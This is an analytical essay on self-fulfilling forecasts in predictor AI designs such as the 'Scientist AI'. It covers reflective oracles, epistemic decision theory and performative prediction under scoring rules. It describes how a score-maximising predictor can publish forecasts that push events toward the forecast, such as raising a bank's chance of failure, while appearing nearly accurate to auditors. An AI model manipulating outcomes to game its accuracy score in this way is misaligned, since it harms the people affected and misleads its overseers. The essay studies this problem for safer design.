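In the Scientist AI design, the sale counts as a "future" variable, like the borrower's default after the last record, because nobody can run a copy of the trained Predictor before its dataset is complete. Only the separate rule about the order of causes and effects keeps the sale fixed.

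### The causal assumptions inside an intervention

The causal model determines what else changes when a number is imposed. In the model used so far, arrows run from the release to the people who read it, so imposing a number does not change the other instance or the trader's copy.

One could instead give the model a variable for "what this program answers to this question", with arrows to both branches' releases and to the trader's copy. Setting that variable changes all of them together but does not change the bank's accounts. The two branches then get 0.60, and the first trader's case gets 0 or 1. Functional decision theorists make this kind of supposition in Newcomb's problem.

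Records of what happened can't show which model is right, because the program has only ever given one answer to each query, and both models fit that. They differ over what would follow if the program gave a different answer. Someone therefore has to choose between them in advance, through how they write the interventional queries or which toy cases they put in the training data. The alternative model also brings back the difficulty with logical counterfactuals.

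The Predictor's ordinary posterior may already link the copies. The prior favours short programs, and a world with one program running in two places takes fewer bits to describe than a world with two unrelated programs. So under the posterior, one instance's answer may well be evidence about the other's. Intervening on one release then discards this evidence along with the misleading evidence it is meant to remove.

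### Predictors that include themselves in their model

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this last idea into a theory. A standard learning agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to each action. The agent in this theory also predicts its own actions, and its hypotheses are about whole "universes" that include the agent itself.

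Their convergence result mainly requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. If it is, the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities, even when other agents in that universe are also learning and changing. If such agents interact for long enough, they also approach a state in which each one's behaviour is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

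They also prove that under a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its surroundings. So the link between copies follows from the preference for simplicity and doesn't need to be assumed separately.

This leads the agents to reason like evidential decision theorists when they make choices. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal reasoner defects, but the agents described by Meulemans and colleagues cooperate, because each takes its own cooperation as a sign that its twin will cooperate too.

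A pure predictor has no rewards, so the results about best responses don't apply to it. The convergence result does apply, and it suggests that a predictor that models itself could learn that two instances answer the same way, and reach 0.60. The result doesn't require the predictor to care about the bank, or show that modelling itself would give it a goal.

The condition is hard to meet, though. A predictor that considers every computable universe is harder to compute than any of them, so its hypotheses don't include a universe that contains the predictor. Statements about the predictor's own answers are a simple example of this problem.

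### Statements about the predictor's own answer

Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) examines sentences that refer to a thinker's own degree of belief. A version for predictors is "This predictor gives this statement a probability below 0.5". The statement is true if the predictor gives it a probability below 0.5 and false if the predictor gives it 0.5 or more.

Suppose we add up the Brier losses for the statement and its negation. The laws of probability require the two forecasts to sum to 1, and the best such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. The statement is then false, so the total loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A predictor that gave 0.5 to the statement and 1 to its negation would have a total loss of only 0.25. Caie concluded that pursuing accuracy can require a thinker to break the laws of probability.

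The trader with the reverse rule produces the same pattern without any self-referring sentence, so the pattern isn't just a trick of grammar. She only needs a copy of the program and a rule for acting against it.

Bengio and colleagues block the grammatical version by building their language in layers. The bottom layer holds ordinary statements. Each higher layer adds statements about the digits of released answers to queries from the layers below. A formal statement about a released answer is therefore at least one layer above the query it concerns, so no query can mention its own answer.

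A statement in ordinary English can be about the predictor's own answer even if it is placed in the bottom layer. For example, someone could submit "The number on the agency's screen at noon is below 0.5" at 11:59, with the answer going straight to that screen. The consistency check would catch this, because the statement's truth value changes with the supposed release and no release matches it. The check would not catch "This program returns less than 0.5 to this query", because the truth of that statement depends on the calculation, whether or not anyone releases the answer.

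### Restoring consistency by randomising

A mathematical device called a reflective oracle removes the contradiction by allowing some random answers. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it for programs that need to predict one another. If two such programs simulate each other, each waits for the other and neither finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which cup holds poison by asking what his opponent thinks he thinks.

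The oracle takes a program and a number *p*, and says whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than *p*.

- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle says yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it says no.
- If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

Programs can query the oracle about any program that uses the same oracle, including themselves. Suppose a program queries whether it will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time at random, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for every program at once.

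If the trader with the reverse rule consults such an oracle about her own sale and sells when it answers no, she sells with probability 0.5, so a forecast of 0.5 is correct. The expected Brier loss is still 0.25, the same as for the answer 0.5 when she consulted a deterministic copy. But the forecast is better calibrated, because about fifty of a hundred such traders sell instead of all of them.

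The oracle doesn't make the answer unique. If the trader with the original rule sells whenever the oracle returns yes, three oracles are consistent. With one she always sells, with another she never does, and with the third she sells half the time. In games between several agents, Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own) corresponds to some reflective oracle. So whoever chooses the oracle also chooses the equilibrium the players reach. The agents in these games follow causal decision theory, comparing what would happen if something replaced their output signal with each possible action.

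*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the device to a system that only predicts. The system forecasts an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time, and sees each bit before it forecasts the next. Its hypotheses include processes that use its forecasts to produce the data.

A reflective oracle fixes a problem in the ordinary theory. Kusum describes an earlier result about a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts. Solomonoff's original predictor repeatedly becomes uncertain about the even bits, although the rule never fails. With a reflective oracle, the predictor learns the rule, and its probability for the correct even bit approaches 1.

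Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. Within a range of forecasts, such as 0.3 to 0.4, those near the edges get less weight. If the total weight of the forecasts in that range grows without limit, the weighted average gap between outcomes and forecasts shrinks to zero.

The theorem applies to the reverse rule repeated forever, where each bit is 1 if the forecast for 1 was 0.5 or less, and 0 otherwise. If the predictor kept forecasting 0.4, every bit would be 1, which the theorem rules out. Its forecasts must therefore converge to 0.5, falling on both sides of it often enough for half the bits to be 1. The forecasts then match the long-run frequency of 1s, even though the rule still sets each bit against its forecast.

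These results are of limited use to a builder. According to Kusum, a reflective oracle is at best "limit computable", meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell when they have settled. The calibration result also needs feedback after every forecast, whereas the Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset and may face a given trader only once. An engineer could add real randomness near a threshold, but this would work only if the trader couldn't copy the random numbers along with the program.

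### Whether a predictor needs a model of itself

A builder might hope to avoid these problems with a predictor that has no model of itself. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) started an exchange about this. In the story, a machine forecasts anything people ask about, and the characters discuss whether its forecasts will become self-fulfilling. An engineer argues that the machine can't separate its answer from the event it predicts, so asking for the probability of the event given the answer is like asking for the probability of the event given itself, which is always 1.

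John Maxwell replied in October 2019 that learning algorithms don't normally treat themselves as special. The machine's model of the world might include the machine itself, as a box on a desk that makes good forecasts, but it would treat that box like any other object. It also can't use its answer as an input, because it hasn't finished working it out. Maxwell compared this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realises that saying so would make investors sell, and looks for a column that will still be true once published. That search is an extra step beyond ordinary forecasting, and a machine without it would just forecast.

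Other participants doubted that the separation would last. They argued that a network that models its own behaviour holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes forecasts and once in its model of the world, so a preference for simplicity should merge the two. Maxwell answered that programs don't automatically have information about their own workings, just as people don't understand neuroscience merely by having brains. Neither side had experimental evidence.

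Demski's distinction between systems that search for fixed points and systems that don't is more useful. A system that searches gives someone a way to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. A system that doesn't search must still output something, and it may drift into a self-fulfilling pattern or keep giving answers that don't match the outcomes they cause. Demski's example was a man who often does whatever the machine predicts he will do. Each forecast makes his behavior slightly more regular, which makes the next forecast more confident, until the two settle into a routine even though nothing searched for it. The Scientist AI searches, because its scaffold explicitly solves for fixed points.

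Within weeks, Maxwell published an argument against relying on his own defence. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes several ways a predictor with no special self-model could still arrive at fixed points.

One way for a predictor to reach a fixed point, where a forecast matches the events that follow from it, is to treat some other forecaster as reliable. Suppose the machine builds its forecast as a story and revises any part that looks implausible. The story includes a famous forecasting system that is always right, and a minister who acts on its forecasts. If the system is wrong in a draft, the draft looks implausible, so the machine changes the system's forecast to fit the events. The minister then acts differently, so the events have to change too. Revision stops when the forecast and the events agree. Maxwell admitted in the comments that this isn't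 certain to happen, because a revision that repairs one part of the story may spoil another.

Another route is nested simulation, in which a machine simulates a forecaster, which simulates a forecaster, and so on until the innermost one runs out of memory and returns nothing. For the bank whose only correct public forecast was 0.60, each layer outside the innermost one makes one of the repeated corrections that lead from 0.30 to 0.60. For the bank that a regulator rescues only after a published forecast of 0.5 or more, the layers alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. The final answer then depends on whether the number of layers is odd or even, which in turn depends on the machine's estimate of its own memory.

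Operators can also carry out the same steps. They ask a question, record the answer in the machine's data, and ask again because the forecast is out of date. They may stop only when the answer stops changing. Two machines that receive each other's forecasts can carry out these steps together, even if neither has any information about itself.

As a partial remedy, Maxwell suggested asking what will happen if people ignore the predictions of the machine and of every other powerful predictor. People could then ask separately about any action they were considering. This should work for forecasts people haven't read yet. It doesn't help with the trader, who already acted on the copy's answer last week.

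### Whether the system can abstain

Since the Scientist AI can withhold an answer, it might seem able to stay silent whenever a query involves its own output. Bowen (2021) gives philosophical support for this in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, arguing that the rational response to the "Probabilistic Liar", in which a person's degree of belief in a statement is evidence about whether it is true, is to suspend judgment. Suspending judgment is different from believing the statement to degree 0.5, which would still be a degree of belief that the statement could refer to.

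Giving no answer works well for the statement about the agency's screen, because the consistency check shows that no released answer could be correct. The trader case is harder because the check returned a single answer with no mismatch, so the scaffold has no reason to abstain. To detect the problem, the scaffold would have to query the Predictor for the probability of the sale, first given that the copy returned 0.9 and then given that it returned 0.1. A large difference between the two probabilities would reveal the dependence, provided the scaffold also had a record that the copy runs the same program. Even this test can fail if the Predictor can work out its own output, because at least one of the two conditions then has probability zero.

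The Predictor never abstains, so if the trader ran a copy of it without the scaffold, she got a number and acted on it. The scaffold can abstain today to avoid publishing a wrong forecast of the sale, but the sale still depended on the copy's number.

She might instead have run a copy of the whole system, including the scaffold, which abstains on queries like hers. Under the original rule, she didn't sell, because "noprediction" isn't a number above 0.5. If the reverse rule was to sell *unless* the copy returned more than 0.5, she sold under that rule. Anyone who knows the system's policy can state either outcome with certainty. The system can't do so under the reverse rule, because if it had confidently answered that she sold, the copy would have given the same answer and she would have kept her shares. Under the original rule, an answer of 0 would have been correct, so the system gained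 nothing by abstaining.

If the scaffold abstained on every query with a copy in the background, it would also withhold useful forecasts. Many people may consult a successful predictor about the same banks and elections, so dependence between instances could be common. In the example of the regulator's two branches, the error was less than two percentage points, and most depositors would rather have a forecast of 0.567 than none.

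## Deciding whether accuracy is a goal to bring about or a standard to meet

A forecaster can sometimes lower her expected loss by changing the event instead of describing it better. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.3 + 0.5*q* after a public forecast of *q*. The only correct public forecast is then 0.60, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If the forecaster publishes 1 instead, the probability of failure rises to 0.8 and her expected loss falls to 0.20. Her forecast is wrong by 0.2, but failure has become so likely that she expects to lose less. She should publish 1 if accuracy is a goal to bring about, and 0.60 if it is a standard to meet.

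Philosophers have had the same argument about human belief. They call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a *credence*, and epistemic decision theory is the study of which credences are best for accuracy. Its founders hoped to explain the rules of rational belief in terms of accuracy, including *conditionalization*, the rule that gave 0.9 in the coin example by updating on the evidence. Many of them are epistemic consequentialists, who hold that "the epistemic good is prior to the epistemic right", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* puts it. At first the founders considered only cases in which a person's credences don't affect the facts.

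### A garden that rewards a false belief

Hilary Greaves dropped that restriction in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (*Mind*, 2013). In her hardest case, Emily is walking through a garden and a child is playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *q*, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − *q*/2. Emily has to settle on a credence about the first child and about each of the others.

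Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work out her expected total Brier loss, assuming that she gives each of the ten children the right probability:

$$(1-q)^2 + 10\cdot\frac{q}{2}\Big(1-\frac{q}{2}\Big) = 1 + 3q - 1.5q^2.$$

If Emily believes what she sees, *q* is 1 and the loss is 2.5, all from her uncertainty about whether the ten other children will come out. If she completely denies it, *q* is 0 and the loss is 1, all from the child on the grass, because the other ten are certain to come out and she is certain that they will. No value of *q* between 0 and 1 gives a lower loss than complete denial. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe" and doubts that a rational person would take it.

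With *n* children in the summerhouse, believing the truth has an expected loss of *n*/4, so taking the bribe gives a lower expected loss when there are at least five. The best choice also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, complete denial has an infinite loss, but Emily would still do best with a credence of about 0.06 in the child she can see. Her expected loss would then be 4.2, compared with 6.9 for believing the truth. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, there is a garden in which taking a bribe gives the best score.

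Greaves compared several ways of evaluating a credence, including a causal and an evidential one. In this garden, Emily's credence both influences what the ten children do and is evidence about it, so causal and evidential theorists agree that denial is best. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his probability of succeeding equals his credence that he will. Causal and evidential theorists both recommend that he have a credence of 0 or 1, because either would turn out to be exactly right.

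Evidential and causal theorists disagree about epistemic versions of Newcomb's problem, which Greaves also discusses. The garden case becomes one if the ten children decided yesterday whether to come out, using a reliable forecast of Emily's credence today. An evidential theorist still recommends denying the visible child, because doing so is evidence that all ten chose to come out. A causal theorist holds the ten children's decisions fixed and recommends against denial, because it adds exactly 1 to Emily's loss whatever they decided.

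Greaves found that a version of the causal theory handled most of her cases well, but that no version gave the intuitive answer in the original garden. She took this as evidence that rational belief is not a matter of producing accuracy.

### Judging a credence by the world as it is

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves confuses evaluating a credence, which is a state that can be more or less accurate, with evaluating the act of coming to have it, which can have good or bad effects. They argue that rational belief depends only on the evaluation of the state.

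The argument starts from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list includes butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". The man should make his purchases match his list, while the detective should make her notes match his purchases. Swapping the margarine for butter to make her notes correct would not make her a better detective.

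The two evaluations have different formulas. Let *c*(*w*) be a person's present credence in a possible world *w*, and let *I*(*p*, *w*) be the inaccuracy of a set of credences *p* in that world. Then

$$\text{state: } \sum_w c(w)\,I(p,w), \qquad \text{act: } \sum_w c(w\,\|\,p)\,I(p,w),$$

where *c*(*w* ‖ *p*) is her credence in *w* on the supposition that she adopted *p*. The act formula takes account of how adopting *p* would change the world. The state formula leaves the world alone and compares different descriptions of it.

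Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She knows that there is a child on the grass and that the other ten will come out, so certainty about all eleven would describe her world perfectly. If she adopted those credences, each of the ten would come out with probability only 1/2, and her expected loss would rise from 1 to 5. The state evaluation does not count that rise. Another state describes her world better than her own does, so Konek and Levinstein judge her irrational.

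They need an extra principle to get this result, because by her own credences there is no child on the grass and her beliefs are perfectly accurate. According to the principle, when a person's credences conflict with chances she knows, she should use the chances to estimate accuracy. They concede that it doesn't hold in every case, since in a different garden she could gain accuracy from false beliefs about the chances themselves. The principle is also hard to apply to a predictor, which has no known chances stored separately from its answers. To detect that a network had given a false answer about a plain fact to gain accuracy elsewhere, an assessor would need a record of that fact.

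Konek and Levinstein apply both evaluations to two more of Greaves's cases, Bob's leap and one in which Alice wants a promotion. Her insecure boss promotes her with probability 1 − *x* if her credence that she will be promoted is *x*. Konek and Levinstein also describe a variant in which a stricter boss is certain to promote her if her credence is below 0.5 and certain not to otherwise. They judge this variant only by the state evaluation.

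| Case | Chance of the event at credence *x* | Best act for accuracy | Credences acceptable as states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily and the visible child | 1, with 1 − *x*/2 for each other child | 0 | 1 |
| Bob's leap | *x* | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Alice's insecure boss | 1 − *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice's strict boss | 1 if *x* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | None |

With the strict boss, a credence of 0.5 has the lowest Brier loss, 0.25, but every credence is irrational as a state, because another would always fit the facts better. Konek and Levinstein accept this, and compare it with a practical case in which the payouts of two buttons depend on Betsy's preferences. Whichever button she prefers pays her \$50, and the other pays \$100. If she has no preference, the first pays \$10 and the second nothing. Her preferences therefore can't match the payouts, and Konek and Levinstein blame the situation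 rather than the account of rationality.

For a single statement, the acceptable states are the fixed points, so the first bank gets 0.60 instead of 1. But for the bank where either calm or a run is possible, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 are all acceptable, and the state evaluation gives no reason to choose one over another.

A forecaster who treats accuracy as a goal would rule out 0.50 there and be indifferent between 0.05 and 0.95. She can choose between two fixed points only when one makes the event more predictable. If another bank had fixed points at 0.40 and 0.95, she would prefer 0.95, because its expected loss is 0.0475 instead of 0.24. She would then announce a 95% chance of failure for a bank that would have had a 60% chance of surviving if she had announced 0.40.

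### Giving up accuracy as the aim

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, thinks the conflict is more fundamental. In her main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Before hearing this, you had a credence of 0.5 in success, conditional on the teacher's claim being true. Conditionalization therefore requires a credence of 0.5, while a causal or evidential decision theorist who wants accuracy would tell you to move to 0 or 1.

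Carr gives three reasons why the evidence can support 0.5. You might have good evidence, from past experience or a brain scan, that you tend to stay uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information is also symmetrical between success and failure. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

Carr agrees that a rational believer should match the world rather than mould it, but denies that we can still call this pursuing accuracy. You know that if you become certain of success, your credence will be perfectly accurate. Yet the state formula, calculated from a credence of 0.5, gives certainty an expected Brier loss of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5. An expected value shouldn't differ from a value you know. Carr concludes that the state formula compares credences as abstract mathematical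 functions, which exist even in worlds where nobody holds them, and doesn't measure the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs. Its defenders still have to explain why a believer should care about that comparison.

Konek and Levinstein answer this kind of objection with an analogy. You could ensure that your partner wants her birthday present by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. This produces a better match than paying attention to what she likes, but only paying attention is a good way to choose a present. They argue that rules of belief are similarly a means of reaching accuracy in the right way. Carr could reply that "in the right way" still needs an explanation.

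Unlike Konek and Levinstein, Carr has a way to choose among self-fulfilling credences, because conditionalization selects whatever number the prior supports. Someone who began with 0.9 in the handstand case should end with 0.9. This works because every number is a fixed point in that case. In the bank-run case, the prior has to cover what the forecaster will publish, as it did when a predictor averaged over its own reports. If she gives probability 0.7 to publishing 0.95 and 0.3 to publishing 0.05, her posterior for failure is 0.68. Publishing 0.68 would raise the probability of failure to 0.86, so the number the prior selects is not a fixed point.

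Selim Berker also attacked the idea of promoting accuracy, in "Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions" (2013). He objected to giving up the truth about one statement to gain it on others, as Emily would if she took the bribe. Carr reports another of his cases, in which 80% of people with an illness don't recover, but believing that you will recover makes you recover. Intuitively, you aren't required to believe that you will. But if the 80% figure applies to patients who lack this belief, 0.2 and 1 are both fixed points. Berker's verdict implies only that you don't have to pick 1, and his objection gives no rule for choosing between the two.

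### A credence that survives its own adoption

James Joyce, the philosopher whose 1998 paper started much of this research, defends a condition called ratifiability. A credence is ratifiable if it still looks best once you suppose you hold it. The idea comes from practical decision theory, where it rules out choices a person would have reason to regret as soon as she made them.

Whether ratifiability blocks the bribe depends on what Emily holds fixed while she compares alternatives. If she holds the children's movements fixed, only a credence of 1 in the visible child is ratifiable. But if she lets their movements vary with her credence, only the bribe is ratifiable, because switching from 1 to 0 would lower her expected loss from 2.5 to 1. So ratifiability gives the intuitive answer only when combined with something like the direction-of-fit argument.

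With the facts held fixed, it gives the same verdicts as Konek and Levinstein's test. It recommends 0.60 for the first bank, nothing for Alice under the strict boss, and any of the three fixed points in the bank-run case. A forecast of a calm bank would be ratified once adopted, and so would a forecast of a run.

Carr discusses an earlier defence in which Joyce separated acts from states. Joyce compared a self-defeating credence with a pill that makes people take one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist would advise taking the pill, since it affects the later prediction, but would still call the resulting choice of one box irrational. Carr replies that the handstand case lacks this structure, because certainty of success is a perfectly good state and the only complaint is that someone with a prior of 0.5 had no evidence for moving to it.

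This objection is strong if one wants to show that everyone should conditionalize. Konek and Levinstein avoid it by allowing any credence in such cases, but they then have no grounds for criticising the jump from 0.5 to 1. That is a serious limitation for anyone assessing a predictor, who needs to detect unsupported jumps to one of several self-fulfilling answers.

### Holding a probability about one's own choice

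Choosing through the prior requires a probability for what one will report. Some philosophers deny that a person can have such a probability while still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, usually summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One argument against assigning probabilities to one's own choices concerns betting. Suppose an operator can publish either 0.05 or 0.95 for the bank and doesn't mind which. Someone offers her, for \$60, a ticket that pays \$100 if she publishes 0.95. She can buy it, publish 0.95 and gain \$40. She would also pay \$60 for a similar ticket on 0.05. If the prices she would pay measured her probabilities, each probability would be at least 0.6 and the two would sum to more than 1. Spohn and Levi also argued that such probabilities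 are useless for choosing, because one evaluates each option by supposing that one takes it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz concluded in "Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?" (2002) that these arguments don't rule out self-prediction. The betting argument depends on a very close link between probabilities and bets, but the ticket gives the operator a new reason to publish 0.95, so we can learn little from the price she accepts about what she expected before the offer. Alan Hájek also rejected the ban, in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016). Yang Liu and Huw Price argued in "Heart of DARCness" (2019) that the ban has a valid core but that some of the disagreement is about terminology.

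For a system that has to estimate its own report, the dispute affects two kinds of query differently. When a scaffold chooses a number for the bank, it needs the probability of failure if it publishes 0.05 and the probability if it publishes 0.95. Neither depends on how likely the scaffold is to publish each number, so Spohn and Levi are right that it can do without that information. But an analyst at another bank may want to know how many worried depositors will arrive next week. That forecast depends on which number the scaffold is likely to publish, so the analyst would get no answer if the system were banned from estimating it.

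In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor can make this estimate without predicting its own choice. It forecasts what the scaffold will publish, much as it would forecast a regulator's decision. The forecast and the choice are harder to separate if the scaffold uses the forecast to make its choice. Suppose the scaffold takes the Predictor's plain report on the bank-run case and corrects it repeatedly until it stops changing. If the Predictor gives a probability *r* to the release of 0.95 and expects 0.05 otherwise, its plain report is 0.05 + 0.9*r*. When *r* is above one half, the report is above 0.50 and the corrections lead to 0.95. When *r* is below one half, they lead to 0.05. The Predictor's forecast of the release then determines the release. A scaffold can avoid this by comparing all the fixed points under a rule that doesn't use *r*.

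Carr shows that anyone who treats accuracy as a goal should be certain of her own credences, because a correct belief about them is always available. She finds this implausible for people, whose introspection is fallible, and it is also doubtful for a network that has no reliable information about its own calculations. If a system were certain of its own report, it would give every alternative probability zero. Evidential theorists would again face the problem of conditioning on an impossible report, so they couldn't compare the system's report with the alternatives.

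### From holding a credence to publishing it

A defender of pure predictors might use the direction-of-fit argument to claim that reporting a posterior involves no decision. On this view, credences are states rather than acts, so someone who only states her credences isn't acting either.

This doesn't follow, and Konek and Levinstein's own argument doesn't support it. They evaluate even *adopting* a credence by its effects. They compare it with building a particle accelerator or reading your sister's diary, both of which might make your beliefs more accurate. Whether to do either is a practical question, even for someone who cares only about accuracy. Publishing a number is even further from merely having a credence, since a forecaster can have a credence of 0.30 and say nothing.

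A rule that a forecaster should always publish what she believes doesn't always determine which forecast she should publish. It works for a rain forecast, because publishing the forecast doesn't change her reasons for her credence. For the first bank, she believes 0.30 if nobody will hear a forecast and 0.60 if she publishes 0.60, so her belief depends on what she publishes and she can't look it up first. In the bank-run case, she would believe 0.05 if she published it, and she would believe 0.95 if she published that instead. Either forecast would be sincere, so the rule doesn't tell her which to publish, or whether to publish at all.

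Publishing a credence is an act, but that doesn't make the credence itself a choice to judge by its effects. A scaffold can publish 0.05 to help the bank survive, while the Predictor's estimates for both candidates remain exactly what the evidence supports. Even private estimates can have effects. The summerhouse children react to what Emily believes before she speaks, and a trader who runs a copy of the Predictor can react to its estimates before they are published. On the direction-of-fit view, the Predictor's estimates should get no credit for those effects. Whether a trained network's estimates do get such credit depends on how its designers score it.

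## Setting the score and the training signal

A designer who marks a forecaster only on accuracy seems to have asked for nothing except honesty. But we have already seen a forecaster gain by publishing 1 for a bank whose only correct public forecast was 0.60. The bank fails with probability *f*(*q*) = 0.3 + 0.5*q* once *q* is public, so her expected Brier loss is

$$f(q)(1-q)^2 + (1-f(q))\,q^2 = 0.3 - 0.1q.$$

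This loss falls steadily as *q* rises, so it is lowest at 1.00, where error contributes 0.04 and uncertainty about the bank contributes 0.16. Any system that minimises this loss will publish 1.00, even though the designer never expressed a preference for failing banks.

### Other scoring rules have the same problem

Oesterheld and colleagues call a report "performatively optimal" if it has the best expected score once its own effect on the event is included. They ask when such a report is also a fixed point. For the Brier loss, setting the derivative to zero shows that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

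$$q - f(q) = f'(q)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where *f*′ is the slope of the response function. The report is honest only if the slope is zero there or the report is exactly one half. If the event follows the forecast, the forecaster exaggerates, moving further from one half than the truth. If the event goes against the forecast, she hedges. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.9 − 0.5*q* because warnings bring help. The honest forecast is again 0.60, but she does slightly better by publishing 0.575, which leaves the bank with a failure probability of 0.6125.

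Other scoring rules don't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that is the only fixed point and some other report scores better. Their proof starts from an event whose probability always matches the forecast, as in the handstand case. Every report is then honest, but some have a higher expected score than others, because the expected score of an honest report is a strictly convex function of the probability and so can't be constant. They then weaken the event's reaction to the forecast slightly, so that only one report is exactly right. If the change is small enough, another report still has a higher expected score. For example, if *f*(*q*) = 0.05 + 0.9*q*, the only honest forecast is 0.50, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Publishing 1 makes the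 probability 0.95 and reduces the expected loss to 0.05.

Such cases are also common. If the response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point with probability zero.

### How large the error can be

The error is small when forecasts have little influence. For a single yes-or-no event and the Brier loss, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error is at most the steepest slope of *f* times the report's distance from one half. If the steepest slope is 0.1, the error is therefore at most 0.05. For the first bank, with slope 0.5, the bound is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.20.

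The distance from the honest forecast can be much larger than the error. Their bound on that distance divides the first bound by one minus the slope, so the second bound becomes useless as the slope approaches 1. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.006 + 0.97*q*, where *q* is the published forecast, but never less than 0.2. The only honest forecast is 0.20, with an expected loss of 0.16. A score-maximiser forecasts 1, the bank fails with probability 0.976, and the expected loss is 0.024. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find an error of 2.4 percentage points, although the forecast had raised the probability of failure from 0.20 to almost 1.

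Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations. With two outcomes and a linear response, the largest errors matched their bound for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, because *f* gets closer to a function that makes every forecast come true.

They then generated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. They measured errors as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. A distance of 0.1 could mean overstating one outcome's probability by 0.07 and understating another's by the same amount. The average error was 0.100, and a quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. The average distance from the honest forecast was 0.152. The error correlated only moderately (0.312) with the strength of the forecast's influence, and the position of the fixed point had a larger, though less reliable,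 effect. The responses were random, not measured from real depositors, so the averages show that errors can easily be substantial, but not how large they would be for a real bank.

### Tuning the rule

A designer can reduce the error by choosing an unusual scoring rule. For a single event with outcome *y* (1 or 0), the exponential rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof is equivalent to the score

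$$S(q,y) = e^{Kq}\left(\tfrac{1}{K} + y - q\right),$$

with higher scores better. It is strictly proper when the forecast has no effect. When the forecast does have an effect, the error at an optimum between 0 and 1 is *f*′(*q*)/*K*, so a larger *K* makes the forecast more honest.

| Rule | Best report for the first bank | Probability of failure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
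| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Exponential, *K* = 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Exponential, *K* = 50 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The improvement makes the score much less sensitive to errors at low probabilities than at high ones. With *K* = 10, the score penalizes the same misreport about 3,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. With *K* = 50, the ratio is about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A network trained on such a score would receive almost no signal for correcting low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect, because the ratio grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

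When a forecast covers three or more outcomes, such as failure, survival and merger, and the designer knows only how steep the response can be, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

Tuning also doesn't make the forecaster neutral between honest answers. In the bank-run case, the Brier loss is the same for 0.05 and 0.95, but the exponential rule gives 0.95 a much higher score, so the forecaster would choose it and start the run. If the labels "fails" and "survives" were swapped in the rule, she would choose 0.05. A designer who picked the rule only to improve honesty would therefore also have determined whether the bank fails.

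### Two forecasters in competition

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast of the outcome under each action people might take in response. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take, it has no further effect once that action is fixed.

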